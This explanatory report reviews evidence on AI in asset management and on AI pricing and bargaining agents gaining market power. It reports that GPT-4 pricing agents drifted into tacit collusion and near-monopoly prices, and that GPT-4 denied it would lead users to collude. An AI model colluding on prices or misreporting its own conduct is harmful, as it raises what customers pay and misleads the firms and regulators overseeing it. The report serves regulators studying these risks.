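Investment funds provide a more direct test, because some adopted AI years before others. In *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management*, Chen, Sialm and Xu (2025) found that hedge funds (lightly regulated funds for wealthy and professional investors) using AI did better than others at first but lost their advantage over time. They counted a fund as AI-driven only if its own strategy description mentioned using AI to predict prices and generate trading signals.

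NBER's summary *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026) reports that AI-driven funds beat other hedge funds by about 50 basis points a month before 2017, but that the difference was indistinguishable from zero afterward. Funds that had adopted AI early also lost their advantage, which is strong evidence against a lasting benefit from being first. AI funds beat non-AI funds run by the same adviser by about 35 basis points a month, so the early lead probably came from the strategies rather than from better firms.

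It is less clear why the lead disappeared. In Meng and Chen's model, AI investors destroy their own returns by trading on similar signals, but this doesn't fit the newest hedge-fund figures well. The average correlation between the returns of two AI funds was 0.021, compared with 0.124 for other funds, and AI funds managed only about $12 billion in 2024. However, an August 2025 version of the hedge-fund paper reported that AI funds moved together more than others, so the low correlation is a fragile finding. Competition could also have come from funds that used machine learning without saying so. The AI group would leave out the most successful of these, and it might also leave out a fund that still has a lead.

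Generative AI gave hedge funds a second chance to get ahead of their competitors. In *Generative AI and Asset Management*, Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) used ChatGPT to score each company's outlook on 14 questions, based on transcripts of its earnings calls. They then measured how much these scores helped explain each fund's trades, beyond ordinary financial data. After mid-2022, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of this measure was associated with 2% to 4% higher risk-adjusted returns a year.

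This measure of adoption is indirect. Adding 14 variables improves the fit of any regression, especially for a fund that holds few stocks, so a high value may partly reflect a concentrated portfolio. The measure had no clear relation to returns before 2022, which counts against that explanation, though concentrated funds could have done better afterwards for other reasons. The returns also cover only the stocks that funds reported holding each quarter, before fees and without short sales.

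The benefit depended on a fund's other resources. Larger, older and more active hedge funds gained, while small, young and less active ones did not, and neither did investment companies without hedge funds. A one-standard-deviation rise in the measure was associated with an extra 1.32% a quarter at hedge funds that had advertised AI jobs before ChatGPT's release, compared with 0.25% at others. Everyone could use the same chatbot, so these differences support the argument that staff and data are harder to copy than a model.

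Part of the advantage may have lasted only about two years. When some traders know more than others, market makers protect themselves by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices. Sheng and colleagues estimate that 21% of hedge funds used generative AI in 2022. That year, the gap was wider for shares that those funds traded heavily, especially on days with earnings news. By 2024, nearly 60% of funds used generative AI and the extra gap on earnings days had disappeared. The 2% to 4% estimate combines returns from 2022 to 2024, so it can't show whether profits faded at the same pace.

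Mutual funds provide the best evidence against a general decline. Hu, Rohrer and Zhang (2025), in *Active Machine-Learning-Based Trading and Mutual Fund Performance*, trained a neural network to predict US share returns from company data, official filings and news, and measured how far each fund's holdings leaned towards the shares it rated highly. From 2002 to 2022, the tenth of funds that leaned most towards these shares beat the tenth that leaned least by 2.4% to 3.0% a year after adjusting for risk. The effect lasted over long periods and was stronger after 2010.

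A fund can favour the same shares as the network without using machine learning, though, because good human stock-pickers would often choose them too. Funds with more AI staff did favour the network's picks more strongly, but once Hu and colleagues had accounted for this, the number of AI staff did not predict returns. The result therefore shows that investors could still profit from this kind of information, but it is weaker evidence about whether an AI lead was the reason some of them did. The data also end just as ChatGPT appeared.

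In the two studies of fund holdings, large hedge funds gained most from generative AI, while small mutual funds were better at following the network's signals. These findings seem to conflict, but both make sense if finding an edge has a fixed cost and trading on it moves prices. A large firm can spread the cost of data and specialists over more money, but its orders move prices further. Growth should therefore help a firm until its trades move prices enough to eliminate the edge.

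### How long would a model lead last?

The leading AI laboratories have stronger models than they have released. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best models available to customers by some months. A fund that rents the best available model gets the same model as every other customer. Only a laboratory, or a fund with early access to its models, could have a lead in the model itself.

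As a rough estimate, suppose a capability lead lasts six months and produces a signal that fades like the GPT-4 headline strategy, whose half-life was about one year. The leader would collect 29% of the signal's lifetime profit before rivals caught up. The interval for that half-life runs from five months to eight years, so the share could be anywhere from 4% to 56%.

The most plausible way for an AI lead to bring lasting profits is for a laboratory to have its next model ready each time rivals match the last one. The laboratory could then stay six months ahead for years, even though no single model would stay ahead that long. Similarly, being the fastest high-frequency trading firm stayed profitable while the closest rivals sped up.

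A lead in AI capability would bring lasting profits only if better models kept finding signals that slightly weaker ones missed. The trading tests described earlier show little sign of this, but they are weak evidence of what a laboratory could do if it gave an unreleased model private data and let it run its own research. The laboratory would also need capital, fast connections to exchanges and people who know how to trade without moving prices. Established funds already have these, and could buy a similar model a few months later.

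Model releases could help to separate the value of a model from that of a fund's other advantages, much as the faster connections in Sweden helped to isolate the value of speed. If a fund's profits come from exclusive access to a better model, they should fall soon after its rivals can use one equally good. Otherwise, the profits more likely come from its data, staff, speed or capital.

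## Do stronger AI agents gain power over prices and bargains?

A trader who buys an underpriced share pushes its price towards its true value. Market power has the opposite effect, because it is the ability to hold prices away from the competitive level. That level is what sellers would charge if each set its own price taking the others' prices as given.

High profits don't prove market power. A shop that uses AI to cut its delivery costs can earn more while its customers pay less. The shop also earns more if its pricing software discourages rivals from undercutting it, but then the extra profit comes from customers paying higher prices than they otherwise would.

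### Faster pricing

Brown and MacKay's *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2019) shows that a firm can raise prices for everyone by updating its own prices more often than its rivals do. Suppose two online shops buy the same allergy tablets for $10 a packet and together sell 200 packets a week. At equal prices each shop sells 100, and each dollar of difference moves 10 sales to the cheaper shop. If both set prices once a week, each charges $20 and makes a weekly profit of $1,000. Neither shop can earn more by changing its price alone. At $21, for example, it would sell 90 packets and make $990.

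Now let one shop update its price every day. Its most profitable price is always $10 plus half of what the weekly shop charges, so if the weekly shop adds $1, the daily shop adds 50 cents the next day. The weekly shop can count on this, so it loses fewer customers by charging more. It chooses the price that maximises

(1 − *w*) × (profit before the rival responds) + *w* × (profit after the rival responds)

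where *w* is the share of the week that remains once the rival can respond, here 6/7.

| How often the other shop updates | Weekly shop's price | Other shop's price | Weekly shop earns | Other shop earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | $20.00 | $20.00 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Daily | $24.00 | $22.00 | $1,120 | $1,440 |
| Continuously | $25.00 | $22.50 | $1,125 | $1,563 |

With daily updates, the average customer pays $22.80 instead of $20, even though the shops have no agreement and neither punishes the other. The example exaggerates the rise because it assumes all 200 customers buy from one shop or the other whatever the price.

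The weekly shop has no reason to match its rival's daily updates, because both shops would then go back to charging $20 and earning $1,000. It would gain, however, by becoming the faster of the two. In trading, by contrast, rivals copy a profitable strategy until little of the profit is left. An advantage in pricing technology may therefore last longer than one in finding mispricings.

Brown and MacKay's data on five large US online retailers of allergy drugs fit this pattern. Two retailers could change prices within an hour, one changed them daily and two weekly. For identical products, the daily retailer charged about 10% more than the fastest retailer, and the weekly retailers about 30% more. Brown and MacKay fitted a model of demand to these data and estimated that the algorithms raised average prices by 5% and profits by 10%. They simulated this effect and did not compare prices before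 and after the algorithms arrived. Slower retailers could also charge more for other reasons, such as more loyal customers.

A later paper by Brown and MacKay, *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, finds that a faster firm can harm customers more if it also commits to a pricing rule for several periods. It can then push prices up even when its rival cares only about immediate profit, and can leave customers worse off than under full collusion.

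### Algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Sellers can also keep prices high by punishing any rival that undercuts them. Economists call this tacit collusion if the sellers never explicitly agree to it. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple algorithms would learn it by trial and error. They used Q-learning, in which each algorithm keeps a table of estimates, *Q*, of the long-run profit from charging each price, given the prices in the previous period. After every period it updates one entry:

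new *Q* = (1 − *a*) × old *Q* + *a* × (*π* + *δ* × best *Q* in the new situation)

Here *π* is the profit just earned, *δ* is the weight on future profit (0.95), and *a* controls how quickly new experience replaces old. With two sellers and 15 possible prices, the table has 15³, or 3,375, entries.

To measure the result, Calvano and colleagues calculated how far average profit had risen from the competitive level towards the monopoly level:

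Δ = (average profit − competitive profit)/(monopoly profit − competitive profit)

With two sellers, Δ was between 70% and 90% at every learning speed and rate of experimentation tested. With four sellers, it was still 56%. If one algorithm cut its price, the other did too, and both then gradually returned to the old price. When the algorithms had no memory of past prices, and so couldn't punish a cut, they priced almost competitively.

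The usual objection to algorithmic collusion is that it takes too long to learn. At typical settings the algorithms needed about 850,000 periods to settle, or eight years at five minutes per period, though profits started to rise much earlier. Training in advance helps only partly, because what an algorithm learns is specific to its partner. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained algorithms with new partners, the profit gain Δ fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered in less than a tenth of the original time.

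Q-learning may also be unusually prone to collusion. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, ran seven other standard algorithms against each other in a market where the cheaper seller gets every customer. Most pairs ended near the competitive price.

### Petrol stations

The best field evidence comes from Germany, where AI pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, had no record of which stations bought it, so they looked for sudden shifts in four signs of automated pricing, such as the number of price changes a day and the speed of response to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if two or more signs shifted within four weeks, and about 20% of stations met this test.

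Stations that adopt software may differ from those that don't, so Assad and colleagues predicted each station's adoption from how many of its brand's stations had adopted. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15% on average, according to a summary with the same title by two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023). Stations with no local competitor saw no increase. This is good evidence of market power, because software that only forecast demand better should have helped those stations too.

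Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them adopted algorithmic pricing. Clark and Ershov report a rise of almost 40%, though MSI (2024) gives 30% in its description of a talk by Ershov. After all the stations had adopted it, each became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match an increase.

If a brand changed its general pricing policy when it introduced the software, the estimate would combine the effects of both changes. The data also don't show whether competing stations used the same supplier, and a shared supplier could make coordination easier.

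### Language models as sellers

Language models can set prices without the long training period. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for rival firms over 300 periods. Each agent saw its own sales and both firms' prices for the last 100 periods. The researchers told each agent to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

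The competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price 1.92. When the instructions said that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, the average price was 1.69 and Δ was about 55%. When they only repeated the profit goal, profits were close to the monopoly level. Avoiding price wars seems to be part of the explanation. Fish and colleagues replaced some agents' notes with a sentence advising them to avoid a price war, and the next price rose by an average of 0.039, about 9% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices.

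A more capable model did not collude more. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.2, using the instructions that had produced near-monopoly profits with GPT-4. Δ was about 43% based on average profit and about 60% based on median profit, both well above zero but below GPT-4's result.

Fish and colleagues accept that their market is simple, and Bichler and colleagues found that the outcome depends heavily on how a firm sets up its agent. Agents that saw the full history of both sellers' prices and chose a new price every period kept prices high against copies of themselves, even when the goods were identical. Agents that saw only a summary and revised their pricing plan every 25 periods moved towards the competitive price. When these agents faced slower-learning algorithms, they earned more by undercutting them.

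Real agents may also be able to communicate with each other. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 test by Andon Labs in which language models used this ability to collude.

### Trading algorithms

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated well-informed traders that used reinforcement learning. The traders earned more than they would have in a competitive market, without any agreement or communication. Dou and colleagues identify two causes. When there is little random trading to obscure what others are doing, the algorithms learn to punish aggressive trading. In other conditions, they give up on some strategies too early, and this learning error also keeps profits high.

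If similar agents all limit their trading, a trading edge could last longer than competition would normally allow. In the earlier model, nine competing traders earned $10,000 each. If they limited their combined purchases to what one trader with no competitors would buy, they would earn about $27,800 each. An agent's steady profits could therefore come from similar agents' restraint instead of its own skill.

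Aaron Brown objects in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025) that collusion means a secret agreement, which these algorithms don't have. The distinction matters in law, but it wouldn't make prices any more accurate. A more serious limitation is that the traders play a simplified game that repeats forever. Slow learning is a weaker objection here than it is for shops, because trading algorithms can interact millions of times in a few days.

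### Stronger and weaker agents bargaining

When two agents negotiate over a single item, the better agent can gain at the other side's expense without any coordination. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees each had $100 to spend and let Claude agents buy and sell belongings for them in four parallel markets. In two of the markets, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's leading model, or the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

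For the same item, Opus sellers got an average of $2.68 more than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. The median price was $12, so these differences are large. The same broken bicycle sold for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. The extra deals may reflect better service, but the price differences only moved money from one user to another.

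The people with the weaker agent showed little sign of noticing. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, deals made by Haiku averaged 4.06 and those made by Opus 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. With so few people, the true share who would prefer Opus could be from about 42% to 76%, so people may still be able to tell the difference. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect.

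The gap was also large in a simulated supply chain. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), GPT-5.2 earned $931 selling to the smaller GPT-5-mini, which earned $680 when the roles were reversed. Patience may explain some of the differences between models. Gemini 3 Pro earned $587 selling to Qwen3-Max, but Qwen3-Max earned only $315 selling to Gemini 3 Pro. Deals took a little over two rounds when Qwen3-Max was the seller and more than four when it was the buyer.

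*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that larger Qwen models got better deals than smaller ones, both as buyers and as sellers. The choice of seller model affected the price more than the choice of buyer model.

These gains may not carry over to opponents who can deal with someone else. The models in *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) mostly ignored how strong their bargaining position was, and sellers with poor alternatives still opened with extremely high prices. Suppose a seller would accept as little as $40 and a buyer would pay up to $100. A strong agent might sell for $80 where a weak one would get $65. But if a second seller with the same costs competes for the sale, the price will fall towards $40 however well either seller's agent bargains.

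### Buyers' agents, new sellers and large firms

Agents that compare every seller's price should weaken sellers' market power, but only if the sellers compete. In Bichler and colleagues' market, buyers compare prices perfectly, so the cheaper seller gets every sale, but some language-model sellers still kept prices high.

Buyers' agents can also gain market power. Fish and colleagues ran auctions in which two GPT-4 agents repeatedly bid for an item worth the same to both. Competition should push the bids up to the item's full value. When the instructions stressed that lower bids mean higher profits, each agent's profit averaged 11.5% of the value, which left the seller with about 77%.

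New competitors also limit prices, and AI could make it cheaper to become one, since a small seller can rent a pricing agent that needs no training. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, Δ fell from 85% to below 60% when an extra seller entered and left at random. This reduced collusion more than any other market change they tried, though prices stayed well above the competitive level.

Evidence from real firms is harder to interpret. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Adams and others, which found that AI jobs' share of all pricing jobs had grown more than tenfold since 2010. Firms that adopted AI pricing also raised their markups faster. Those markups could come from market power, lower costs, or prices that track demand better. They also don't show whether AI concentrates sales in fewer firms. An industry can become more concentrated because its best firm offers lower prices, and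 sellers in a less concentrated industry may all charge too much.

Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, describes in *Monsters in the deep?* (2024) how AI could concentrate financial markets. Investors would move their money to the best-performing algorithms, so other traders would run out of funds and leave. Prices would be more accurate in normal times, but the remaining traders would be more alike and could make a crisis worse. Hall presents this as a thought experiment about the future, although he says the same process has already driven people out of the fastest kinds of trading.

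### What a regulator would need to measure

Clark and Ershov note that in most countries, a firm that adopts pricing software on its own breaks no competition law, even if prices rise as a result. Authorities can still hold firms responsible for what their software does. In May 2026 Daniel Glad, a criminal enforcement official at the US Justice Department, said a company can't claim to take antitrust compliance seriously if nobody there understands its pricing technology. "'The model did it' is not compliance," Glad added, in remarks that Fish and colleagues quote. In 2024 Hall called for trading algorithms to have automatic loss limits and human oversight that includes a kill switch.

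A firm can't establish compliance by asking its agent. GPT-4 answered no when Fish and colleagues asked whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers.

An agent's profit and price don't reveal its effect on the market either. In the allergy-tablet example, the daily shop earns more and charges less than the other shop. MacKay and Brown warned the UK's competition authority in a letter that a fast algorithm can look competitive while it raises prices at every firm. A regulator who compared the two shops would see prices of $22 and $24 but miss that both had charged $20 before.

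Regulators therefore need an estimate of what prices would have been without the agents. They could follow the petrol study and compare how margins change where none, some or all of the sellers have adopted the software, and where a seller has no competitors. This would be much easier if regulators knew who uses which software, and Clark and Ershov recommend a census of the software.

Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could also obtain a firm's algorithm and test it in a simulated market. A tester could, for example, cut a rival's price and see whether the algorithm retaliates. But Δ fell from 85% to 20% when algorithms faced new partners, which suggests that a test against an unfamiliar opponent could miss most of the collusion. The tester would need the agents that actually compete with each other, with the same instructions, data and timing. Even then, a test for retaliation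 would not detect the effect of faster pricing, because that effect doesn't depend on retaliation.

In bargaining, regulators could compare the prices different agents get for the same item, as Anthropic did. Customer complaints would be a poor substitute if people with weaker agents don't realise they are paying more.
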